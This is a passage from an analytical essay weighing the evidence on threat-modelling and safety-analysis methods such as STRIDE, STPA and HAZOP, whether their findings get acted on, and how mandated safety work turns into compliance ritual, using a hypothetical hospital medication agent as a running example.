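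Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equivalent. They counted them as equivalent in precision if the difference was no more than five percentage points. The test doesn't support their conclusion that the versions are not equivalent, because the scores varied too widely to show either a difference or equivalence. One part-by-part team reported 7 correct threats and 63 false ones, and each group had a team that reported no correct threats.

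Precision was about 0.4 here, compared with 0.81 in the publishing study, probably partly because the marking was stricter. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as false if the pair had left out its description or the assumptions behind it, even if they had matched the right category to the right part of the system. The pairs also had only about two hours. Precision depends so much on the marking rules that comparing figures from different experiments is a poor way to compare the methods.

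One study with practitioners suggests that these measures overlook how important the threats are. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a modified version in which the team first identifies what is valuable in the system, adds this to the diagram, and then follows whole scenarios instead of single parts. The 15 participants worked for two automotive organisations. In each organisation, the researchers watched two teams analyse the same system, one with each method. The teams found threats at the same rate with both methods, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

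Four teams are far too few to establish that eSTRIDE is better, but if the pattern holds, two methods with identical recall could differ greatly in value. For a hospital, finding the forged referral letter matters more than finding ten threats to the canteen menu. The small effect of expertise fits the claim that procedures help non-experts, but it could equally mean that the experts in this small group weren't much more expert than the others.

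The main experiment on safety methods is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Three groups of seven students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once each, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The assignments rotated so that every technique was used on every system. The students received two hours of training in each technique and then had two hours to write safety requirements, such as a rule that train doors stay shut while the train is moving.

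| Technique | Average recall | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, and so was the extra time that STPA took. But "recall" means something different here. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of the requirements each system ought to have, so they used

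recall = requirements reported with one technique ÷ requirements reported with all three techniques.

The 0.44 recall for STPA can't be compared with the 0.36 for STRIDE as a share of real problems found, because it was calculated from only the requirements that the three techniques produced. If the reports on the train doors contained 44 requirements from STPA, 33 from FMEA and 23 from fault trees, the recall figures would be 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23 whether the doors needed 100 requirements or 1,000. The three published averages add up to exactly 1, so the experimenters apparently counted a requirement again each time another technique produced it, unless no two techniques ever produced the same one. With repeats counted, three perfect techniques would each have scored 0.33.

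Students in the experiment produced more requirements with STPA, and more kinds of requirements. STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but yielded nearly twice the share of requirements, so the extra time does not fully explain the difference. Still, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not report how many requirements were wrong or trivial. Counting requirements may also favour STPA, because it leads analysts to write a rule for preventing each unsafe command, whereas fault tree analysts look for the causes of one event. The students also worked in groups, so the comparison rests on nine reports rather than 21 independent results.

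Results from a single experiment of this kind may not replicate. Mbaka and Tuma describe one in which a visual method of risk assessment helped participants identify threats better than a textual one. When researchers repeated it, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls identified. The advantage of STPA may well be real, but it would be more convincing if another group with no stake in the method had reproduced it.

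### Would the methods have found the causes of real accidents?

One way to avoid judging a method by its own output is to test it against past accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. Evaluators then judged which contributing causes each method would have identified if it had been applied to the whole plant beforehand. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at operators' mistakes), and the management oversight and risk tree (which also covers management failures).

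The evaluators judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors overall, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human ones, and 33% of those in management and the flow of information. They expected the methods to cover management problems mostly in general terms, without identifying the specific problem behind the incident. For example, a hospital analysis might record that "communication between staff may fail", which is true of every hospital and would not have led anyone to the laboratory result that arrived at 9:20.

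Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest contributors to identify. In the hospital, the clinician who approves a dose based on the 9:00 figures has misdiagnosed the state of the process. The finding fits Leveson's complaint that the older methods are better at finding failing parts than at finding people and organisations that misunderstand the situation. But it does not show that STPA would do better, because Suokas and Pyy did not include STPA, and no similar test of it against a set of past accidents appears to exist.

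These figures are probably optimistic. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, which made it easy to conclude that a guide word would have led to the cause. They also judged what a skilled team could have found with the methods, not what an actual team did find. That gap can be large, as it was for the publishing students, whose catalogue contained every threat on the researchers' list. Because the contributing factors came from real incidents, this reference list contains fewer purely hypothetical threats. But it leaves out every hazard that had not yet caused an incident, which may be most of the hazards for a new kind of system.

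Practice also departs from the textbook version that evaluators have in mind. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators following Britain's 1992 safety-case regulations for the industry. A large majority had modified the published HAZOP guidelines in their own ways. The companies also differed in how they treated start-up, shut-down and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal operation, and Rushton and colleagues thought some of the procedures were deficient here. This variation matters because maintenance errors were among the contributors that Suokas and Pyy found hardest to identify.

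Rushton and colleagues observe that HAZOP's guide words give a team several chances to notice the same hazard. The repetition also makes meetings tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes. Whether the method is as complete in practice as on paper depends heavily on how well the leader and the team interpret the guide words. The survey did not count hazards, so it doesn't show how much the companies lost or gained by their changes. Because of those changes, a recall figure for "HAZOP" may not apply to what a given company calls HAZOP.

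### Do different teams reach the same results?

The publishing teams attended the same lectures and used the same catalogue, but their recall ranged from 13% to 96%, so the method alone did not determine what they found. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared independent analyses of the same object in industry, using HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. The analyses yielded a lot of useful information for preventing accidents but left obvious gaps.

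Suokas attributes many of the omissions to the search, which is more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. The guide word "more" gives a team a starting point, but the team still has to think of the causes. Two teams in the hospital could both follow the procedure correctly, yet one might respond to "more dose" with a misplaced decimal point and the other with a nurse who gives a second tablet because the first wasn't recorded.

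The largest test with professionals was ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a regulator each analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and facilities for ships, trucks and a pipeline. To limit accidental differences, the organisers gave every team the same documents, arranged a site visit, circulated the answers to questions, and had the teams agree on common assumptions.

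*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams still gave very different estimates of how often the same accident would happen and how bad it would be. Ranking the accidents by a probabilistic approach could lead to completely different conclusions from ranking them by a deterministic one, which sets likelihood aside. But the teams that took the probabilistic approach largely agreed on the ranking, even though their frequency estimates differed.

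That last finding is encouraging for anyone who uses an analysis to set priorities. Two teams can disagree about whether a forged letter will succeed once a year or once in ten years and still agree that it deserves attention before a failed printer. But if the calculated risk is compared with a fixed limit, the choice of team might determine whether the hospital passes. The finding also makes Microsoft's advice to set priorities by impact instead of by impact times likelihood look more consequential, since switching from one to the other could reorder the whole list.

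A team's own estimate of its uncertainty is unlikely to reveal the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier system reliability exercise in which each team gave an error range for its estimate, but the teams' estimates were spread much more widely than those ranges suggested. They also note that analysts have obtained significantly different results from the same computer program, so standard software does not remove the variation either.

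Disagreement between teams has a useful side, because teams that miss different things can cover for each other. Suppose each team finds 36% of the threats and their misses are independent. Two teams together would find

1 − 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.59,

or 59%, and three would find 74%. The real gain would be smaller, since some threats are hard for everybody and teams with the same training tend to share blind spots. But the researchers in the publishing study found no threat that the teams consistently forgot in the two categories they examined, and more hours did not go with more threats. Having a second team start afresh may therefore be a better use of 25 person-hours than asking the first team to double its effort. None of the experiments tested this directly.

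A reviewer can also check how a team worked. *Quasa* describes a checklist for finding deficiencies in how a safety analysis was carried out. In a trial that compared the results with accidents and critical incidents, the checklist revealed most of the significant deficiencies. Such a check needs a record of the analysis, but Rushton and colleagues found that some offshore companies wrote down only the items that required action. A reviewer can't tell from such a record whether the team considered a hazard and judged the existing protection sufficient, or never thought of it. Rushton and colleagues add that the amount a team records doesn't correspond in any simple way to how effective its study is.

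### The missing comparison group

None of these studies tests the advocates' central claim, that STRIDE finds threats people would otherwise miss. Testing it requires a comparison group that analyses the same system without STRIDE. A recall of 0.36 would favour STRIDE if unaided teams scored 0.10, but not if they scored 0.40, and the STRIDE experiments rule out neither score.

Some experiments come fairly close to testing this. Scandariato and colleagues describe one in which 63 students used either attack trees or misuse cases, a method in which people brainstorm ways to abuse each function of a system without a checklist. The students using attack trees found more threats, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct or relevant. Both groups also had a method and a notation to guide them. In another experiment, seven professionals used two libraries of reusable threats and found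 similar numbers and kinds of threat with each, but the results don't show how they would have done without a library.

The third year of the publishing study comes closest to testing how teams do with and without STRIDE. Before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote security requirements for login and access control. All four neglected login, although their instructions explicitly asked for it, and assumed that the system would know who its users were. None wrote a rule about who may delete information. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and protected channels for sending credentials. They also considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake one.

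STRIDE may not account for all of this striking improvement. The students were looking at the same problem for a second time, after designing the controls themselves and spending many more hours on the system. A second round of open discussion might have produced some of the same requirements. The students also used another published framework in the first round, so that round doesn't show what they would have found unaided. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary and ask for a controlled experiment.

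Recent work does not seem to have filled the gap. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a new method for organisations that rely on cloud services and calls STRIDE's weaknesses "well documented". But the weaknesses it lists, such as dependence on a good diagram, do not show whether a team would be better off without STRIDE. Experiments with practitioners also remain rare. Mbaka and Tuma looked at 15 replications in neighbouring fields of software engineering, including their own, and found that 73% had used only academic participants.

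Besides finding practitioners, researchers would need a reference list of threats that is fair to both groups. A list taken from STRIDE's catalogue would give no credit for a real threat that only the unaided teams thought of. They could instead combine the correct findings of both groups, as judged by people who do not know which group reported what, and add some flaws that the researchers had deliberately built into the system. Both groups would need the same hours and the same general training in security, or the experiment might measure the benefit of the training rather than the method. A third group that gets STRIDE's catalogue but no diagram would also help, because the catalogue and the diagram might contribute very different amounts.

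Such a trial would have to be large. Recall among the ten publishing teams had a standard deviation of 0.25. If other teams vary as much, a trial with ten teams in each group would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 30 percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points, a trial would need about 44 teams in each group, or roughly 350 people in total in teams of four. A hospital would probably care about a 15-point difference, especially if the forged letter were among the threats that accounted for it, but no published experiment on STRIDE has been nearly large enough to detect one reliably.

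## Do the systems become safer, and does the benefit survive a mandate?

Even a trial large enough to show whether STRIDE improves recall would not show whether patients are safer. Finding a threat protects patients only if someone with authority decides to act on it, someone builds the fix, and the fix stays in place.

Suppose the hospital's team finds that a clinician can approve a dose based on figures that later change. To fix this, the vendor has to add a check that compares those figures with the current record. The medical director has to accept that some approvals will lapse and that busy clinicians will have to approve those orders twice. A year later, the vendor speeds up the agent by letting it read a stored copy of the record. Unless somebody notices, the agent will now compare the old figures with themselves, so every approval will pass and the patient will be no safer than if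 the team had never met.

The losses along this chain multiply. If a team finds 40% of the threats, managers act on 70% of those, engineers finish 80% of the fixes, and 90% of the fixes still work a year later, the hospital has dealt with

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.20,

or one threat in five. A better method that found 50% of the threats would raise this to 25%. Persuading managers to act on everything the team already finds would raise it to 29%, with no change of method at all.

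Few studies follow findings past the first link, and the most detailed ones come from organisations that wanted to do the analysis.

### New York City Cyber Command

New York City Cyber Command defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of Cyber Command's 67 staff in 2017 and checked the results after 30 and 120 days. The 25 had worked in IT for nearly 15 years on average, but none had ever applied a threat-modelling method.

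They learned one called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. The analyst states what the defence is meant to achieve, lists the assets that serve that aim, and picks the one that all the others depend on. The analyst then works out what that asset does, what it needs to do it, and what could take those things away, by malice or by accident. In the hospital, the central asset might be the patient record, which needs prompt laboratory results, so a backlog at the laboratory would count as a threat. The analysis ends with a plan of defence.

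The training took two hours. In the first hour, participants practised as a class on the Galactic Empire from Star Wars and an invented online shop. In the second, each participant applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. The 25 plans contained 147 mitigations. By the participants' own account, 33% of these were new, 31% improved on something the city already did, and 36% were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the plans would address the threats listed in them, but that only 16 were detailed enough to implement immediately. One analyst's whole plan for protecting a monitoring system was to set up and test a fail-over and improve the procedures for controlling and undoing changes.

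The participants then acted on their plans unusually fast. Within a week, six of them had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods. The leaders later made the board part of their normal project management. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants said they had implemented at least one of their mitigations.

After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues counted eight new kinds of control, all still in place. That count seems a little generous. For physical access to network equipment and for computers up to five decades old, they report only that the city was working with partners on the problem. For three of the other controls, they could check the organisation's records:

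| Control | What the organisation did | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts | Attackers abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts; the second login step stopped five attempts, and a limit on wrong passwords stopped two |
| Monitoring | Put sensors on 1,331 machines that nobody had been monitoring | 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical and 135 of high severity |
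| Bug bounty | Invited outside researchers to attack a web service for 24 hours | 17 researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities, which the organisation repaired |

The five blocked takeovers are the best evidence that the city became safer. An attacker who fails at the second login step has presumably got past the password, so without the new control those accounts would probably have been taken over. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret, because sensors on 1,331 machines in any large city's network would record attempts, and nobody knows how many of the 541 would have succeeded. The engineer in charge of the sensors thought all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nearly two-thirds were rated below high severity.

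It is also unclear how much of this was due to threat modelling. The study had no comparison group, because the organisation could not spare staff for an experiment and 25 people would have been too few to compare methods. The participants were volunteers, the leaders judged their own staff's plans, and one of the study's authors worked for the organisation. Multi-factor login was standard advice by 2017. Many of the same controls might have followed if a visitor had spent an hour asking each employee what worried them and the leaders had then put up the same board.

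Some details suggest that the exercise helped more with decisions than with discovery. Thirteen participants said it had shown them nothing new, and seven of those saw it as a rearrangement of ideas they already used. A month later, only 13 of the 25 could identify a "critical capability", one of the method's basic terms. But participants reported that they could now explain to their leaders why a threat mattered. Many of them probably already knew about the missing login step but had no good way to get anyone to pay for a fix. If so, the result is weak evidence about recall and stronger evidence that it helps to have an occasion when staff raise problems and managers have to respond.

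### Google's outages

Google has used STPA to look for ways its software services could fail. In a pilot that Mylius cites and Falzone and Thomas described in *STPA at Google* (2021), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Falzone and Thomas concluded that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done it earlier. If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months, which is very little work to prevent four major incidents.

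However, the judgement was the company's own, and it was made in hindsight, like the estimates for the Finnish process plants. The claim also assumes the rest of the chain, since listing a defect prevents an outage only if somebody gives up other work to repair it. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. These points don't make the claim false, but the claim is direct evidence only for the first link.

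USENIX, a computing association, later published a fuller account by Google engineers. It describes a 2021 outage that began with an automatic system for saving resources. The system measured how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the service's allowance if it seemed too large. The measurement for one critical service was far too low, so the system, working as designed, scheduled a cut to below what the service needed.

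Google's engineers had foreseen that a cut might be wrong, so they had built in a delay of several weeks to give someone time to step in. But the system sent no alert about the pending cut. The cut took effect after the delay, and the service failed. In terms of the chain, people had imagined the threat, decided to act and built a fix that was still in place on the day of the outage. The fix didn't work because a delay protects a service only if somebody knows the delay is running. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by holding suspicious orders for a pharmacist's review without alerting the pharmacist.

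The engineers report that STPA has since revealed hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems, and that each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' work. They addressed these scenarios with quick repairs and with larger changes that went through the company's normal planning. This is better evidence than the pilot's, because the findings came before any outage and people acted on them. But the article doesn't give the number of scenarios that Google fixed, or compare outages in the systems it analysed with outages in the rest. If a scenario never happens, the fix may have prevented it, or it might never have happened anyway. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, also claims that the method prevented major incidents at Google, but gives no figures.

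Google had more trouble getting its engineers to use the method. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that engineers found the usual examples, such as a lost Mars lander, interesting but irrelevant to pure software. The trainers therefore built a three-day workshop around a real Google system. Registration filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Those who came enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own system, even though they were volunteers at a rich company with in-house experts to help them and examples from their own workplace. The company then turned to short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework.

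### What happens to the findings elsewhere

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. Most of the organisations had no strict process for following up the problems their threat models revealed. The security team pursued some severe ones, and whether the rest were followed up depended on the team that had built the software.

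Decisions often went no further than the product owner, the person who sets a software team's priorities. One interviewee's product owner didn't find the work "exciting enough right now". Senior managers rarely attended the sessions. They received a report afterwards but could not always interpret it, and several interviewees said managers did not consistently follow it up.

Threat modelling often came too late for fixes to be easy. Security teams had a backlog of high-risk applications that were already running, so they often analysed a system when its design was expensive or impossible to change. When another company hosted the software, even a modest fix could require a support ticket, long email exchanges and phone calls. A hospital that buys its agent from a vendor is in this position for almost every fix. In one of the more encouraging cases, an organisation threat-modelled a product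 while it was still deciding what to buy, and interviewees said this later prevented a specific ransomware attack. Before the hospital signs a contract, it can insist that approvals lapse when the record changes, but after signing it can only request this.

The interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that teams should revisit their threat models regularly, but teams mostly made one and didn't update it. None of the organisations had software that prompted a new analysis when a system changed. Penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, gave them a partial safeguard. These tests tended to find problems that teams had already read about in the threat model but never fixed.

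Most of the organisations encouraged threat modelling but required it only for some sensitive or business-critical applications. The interviewees feared that making it compulsory would destroy people's interest. One expected that under compliance requirements people would "just not write stuff down anymore". The interviewees also said that findings were especially likely to lead to no action when a policy required the analysis, because then people "just want a list, and ticked off".

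This account is plausible and comes from people who watched it happen, but it is weak evidence that the mandate was the cause. The organisations required threat modelling for particular kinds of application, which may also be the hardest to change. Most interviewees were advocates of threat modelling whose job was to win colleagues over, so they had reason to prefer persuasion to a mandate. The Dutch government's cyber security centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts, and the sample included nobody who had tried threat modelling and given it up. One interviewee called threat modelling "an article of faith", and Verreydt and colleagues found that the organisations had no good way to measure whether it worked.

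### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have better data on what happens when a voluntary safety procedure becomes mandatory, because hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items that the team confirms before, during and after an operation, including the patient's identity, the incision site, allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether any sponges remain inside the patient.

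A surgical checklist differs from a threat model because the people who wrote it had already found the dangers and chosen the precautions. A hospital that adopts it mainly has to carry them out. The surgical evidence is therefore relevant to whether people take precautions and keep taking them, but not to whether a search for threats would find fewer of them if it were compulsory.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients treated before and after. Local teams trained the staff and guided them through it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger rollout. The province's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.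 They used health records to compare the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study and by about 8% in Ontario, where the fall could easily have been chance.

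One explanation is that many Ontario teams responded to the mandate by ticking the boxes without doing what the items called for. Hospitals reported almost universal use, but they were reporting publicly on themselves, and the researchers did not observe any operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leading figure in patient safety, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the checklist probably had little effect because staff were not really using it.

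But the first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were observing them. The fall from 1.5% to 0.8% is based on fewer than 90 deaths in total. Half of the hospitals were in poorer settings, where death rates were higher and had further to fall. At the four richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals were much more like those four than like the hospital in rural Tanzania. Some of them may also have already been doing most of what the checklist required, in which case even perfect use would have changed little.

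The gap between the studies therefore can't be taken as the effect of making the checklist compulsory, because the hospitals, training, patients and amount of supervision also differed. Observers in Ontario's operating theatres could have tested Leape's explanation directly. The first study did something similar, and found that the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six of the safety steps it tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Even with training and researchers present, teams missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

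The Ontario result is also less damning than it sounds. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to an increase of about 3%. That rules out anything like a halving, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If the observed fall was real, it amounted to

106,370 × (0.0071 − 0.0065) ≈ 64

fewer deaths in three months.

### Security that somebody else requires

Studies of data breaches at American hospitals are consistent with the Dutch interviews. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before suffering a breach later had fewer security failures. The association was weaker when outside pressure prompted the investment, and they conclude that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones.

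However, an organisation that buys protection voluntarily probably differs in other ways too. Its managers may also read the alerts, train the staff and replace old machines. Some of the apparent benefit of volunteering may come from having such managers, and withdrawing the requirement would not create more of them.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes hospitals that adopt security technology substantively, by building it into their daily work, from those that adopt it symbolically, to look responsible to outsiders. Across several thousand hospitals, more security technology did not by itself go with fewer breaches, and symbolic adoption made the technology less effective. Angst and colleagues inferred the type of adoption from records and did not observe staff at work. All breach statistics are also hard to interpret because a hospital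 with good security notices more breaches. But the result fits the chain well, since a product that is installed but never used fails at the third link while appearing on the inventory as a success.

A requirement can also fall short when people follow it sincerely. *Compliance Cautions* (2020), a second study led by Stevens, examined three American security standards line by line, for tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. It found 148 weaknesses that would remain even if an organisation did everything its standard required. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems, and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

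New York is an example of such a gap. Stevens and colleagues report that before the training, the city's defenders were following the applicable federal, state and local standards, yet the privileged accounts that attackers later targeted had no second login step. More than half of the 25 participants were unsure which policies or programmes they should use to assess the city's security. One who did know said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment" and thought the assessments were too far apart.

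### The case for requiring it anyway

Mandates look bad in these comparisons partly because they are compared with organisations that had already chosen to take threat modelling seriously. For most organisations, the realistic alternative to a mandate is no threat modelling. The agency responsible for defending New York City did none before researchers arrived. Google's experience suggests that even among people who sign up for the training, most don't go on to do the analysis.

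Suppose 100 hospitals run similar agents, and each would otherwise have ten dangerous medication errors a year. If 20 hospitals volunteer for a serious analysis and halve their errors, they prevent 100 errors a year. If a regulator requires the analysis at all 100 hospitals and it becomes so perfunctory that each prevents only one error, the total is also 100. A mandated analysis can therefore be one-fifth as effective per hospital and still prevent as many errors overall. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the 20 volunteers' analyses become as perfunctory as the rest. If the volunteers carry on as before, every error the other 80 hospitals prevent is a gain, though the regulator has to weigh that gain against the hours those hospitals spend.

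A requirement can also strengthen the second link, where the Dutch organisations lost many findings. Security specialists there struggled to get time and money from their managers, and a product owner could drop a finding because other work seemed more interesting. Specialists can cite a legal duty when they ask for resources or argue that a finding should be fixed. But the duty doesn't supply more specialists, and several of the Dutch security teams already had too few people to support the development teams that wanted help. If a rule suddenly doubled the number of analyses, each would probably get less expert attention.

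Whether the benefit survives a mandate depends largely on which link the rule addresses. If a regulator requires every hospital to have a threat model, an inspector can confirm that the document exists but learns almost nothing about the other three links. A regulator that instead requires multi-factor login on privileged accounts has already found the threat and decided on the fix for every hospital, and an inspector can check the fix by trying to log in. New York's most convincing result came from this kind of control, so a specific rule might have protected those five accounts without any threat modelling. But regulators can write specific rules only for threats they already know about, so somebody at the hospital would still have to notice that a laboratory result can arrive between the agent's proposal and the clinician's click.

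## How does threat modelling become a compliance exercise?

A threat model is a compliance exercise if people produce it to satisfy a requirement and nothing they could have found would have changed a decision. Hardly anyone sets out to write one. In most of the documented cases, capable people worked hard and became more confident without reducing the danger. Those cases come mainly from accident inquiries, because few other people examine old safety paperwork closely.

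### Why paperwork can stand in for safety

If the hospital agent harms nobody in its first year, the hospital may have analysed it well or been lucky. Its board, insurer and regulator want some assurance either way, and the hospital can show them activity, such as workshops and signed documents. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, call this activity "safety work" and the prevention of injury "the safety of work". They argue that organisations offer evidence of safety work because it is extremely hard to demonstrate that people won't get hurt.

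Rae and Provan think safety work has some value even when it prevents no injuries. An organisation that did none could not persuade outsiders that it was doing enough, and they would not let it keep operating. The hospital might therefore reasonably write part of its threat model for outside readers. This becomes a problem when its own managers read that part and think they have learned something about the agent.

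Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it gives people more confidence in safety than its information about real problems justifies. They point out that regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the hospital's board is 90% sure that the agent is safe, and that a review passes 95% of safe agents. If the review also passes 20% of unsafe ones, a pass should raise the board's confidence to

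0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98.

If it passes 90% of unsafe agents, the figure is

0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90,

so the board has learned almost nothing. The two reviews could produce identical reports.

Rae and Alexander looked for real examples in the official reports on four accidents. Each example had to be an activity that people expected to reveal something about safety and that concerned a cause of the accident, yet left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. The Dutch product owners who heard about a problem and preferred other work would not count, because they knew about it. The test works only in hindsight, since a sound analysis of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged. Before an accident, it helps to ask instead whether a different finding *could* change the decision.

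### The conclusion comes first

In April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had to check that cement was sealing an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe. If the seal was sound, the pressure should have stayed low, but in three tests it rose. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", a previously unknown squeezing of the pipe. They then tested through a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and counted the test as passed even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died. Earlier that day, according to Rae and Alexander, a ceremony on board had celebrated seven years without a lost-time accident.

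A bad test result can mean that the system is faulty or that the test is. Someone with good reason to trust the system is often right to suspect the test, so the crew's first reaction was not absurd. The danger is questioning only the unwelcome results. Before the space shuttle mission that preceded the loss of Columbia, a report put the probability that one area of the fuel tank would shed no foam at 99%. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Accident investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing the piece of foam that mattered. When foam did strike Columbia's wing in 2003, managers wanted engineers to prove that the shuttle was *unsafe*.

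Budgets and deadlines can also determine a study's conclusions before it starts. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, describes pressure on teams not to make recommendations, or not to review part of a plant, because there is no money to fix what they might find. He also reports that study leaders are often told how many days a study will take, when they should estimate this themselves after looking at the drawings. Feltoe draws on his own experience of leading such studies. He considers most of the failures he lists infrequent, but names insufficient time as one of two common ones.

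The hospital could easily do the same. If it has announced the agent's starting date and the threat model is due a week earlier, the team can still discover that approvals may be based on old laboratory results. But reporting this as a reason to wait would mean cancelling the staff training and renegotiating with the vendor, while writing "clinician reviews every order" in the safeguards column is much easier.

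### The people doing the work cannot change the design

In 2009 the Australian government began paying for insulation in private homes. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted when metal staples went into foil insulation. At a meeting that February, industry representatives had told the programme's officials about deaths in New Zealand involving the same material. The officials then hired consultants and held risk workshops, but nobody invited the electrical trades. The officials later maintained that they had hired experts in the risks, while the consultants said they had only guided the discussion.

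The final risk register left out training and workplace safety, although people had raised both before the workshops began. The structured exercise seems to have lost knowledge that people already had. It also gave the officials something to cite when they assured the minister of a "comprehensive risk assessment".

Even specialists inside an organisation may have little influence on the design. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and social activities, and struggled to change the physical workplace. Line managers' objectives took priority over the safety staff's advice, and the staff often could not say what a task was for.

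An independent reviewer is also deliberately separate from the design. The separation does no harm if the designers have to answer the reviewer's questions and somebody has to respond to the findings. But an outside consultant who analyses the hospital agent from the vendor's brochure can't find out how the vendor assembles the prompt, and the vendor may never see the report.

### Effort goes where an auditor looks

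Auditors usually can't check all of an organisation's work, so they check its system for controlling that work. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations respond by making themselves auditable. They may carry out activities for the auditor that have little effect on the real work, or they may organise the real work around the auditor's categories. Power calls such audits rituals of verification, which reassure people whether or not they reveal much.

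The inspection of Boeing 787 batteries is an unusually clear example. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, CT-scanned every battery for stray particles and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either kind of defect. The company could still have truthfully told an auditor that it had scanned every battery.

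Auditors can also check the wrong thing. In the first months of the Australian insulation programme, they inspected fewer than 1% of installations. They were mainly looking for fraud, which is easier to detect by checking invoices than by inspecting ceilings. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a butcher whose written plan for controlling hazards was untrue but satisfied inspectors until an outbreak.

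Rae and Alexander count 58 uses of "compliance" and 18 of "risk" in the official report on the 787 battery, but this is weaker evidence of the problem than the scanner. The investigators were examining how the battery was certified, so they would have used "compliance" often anyway.

### Adding is easier than removing

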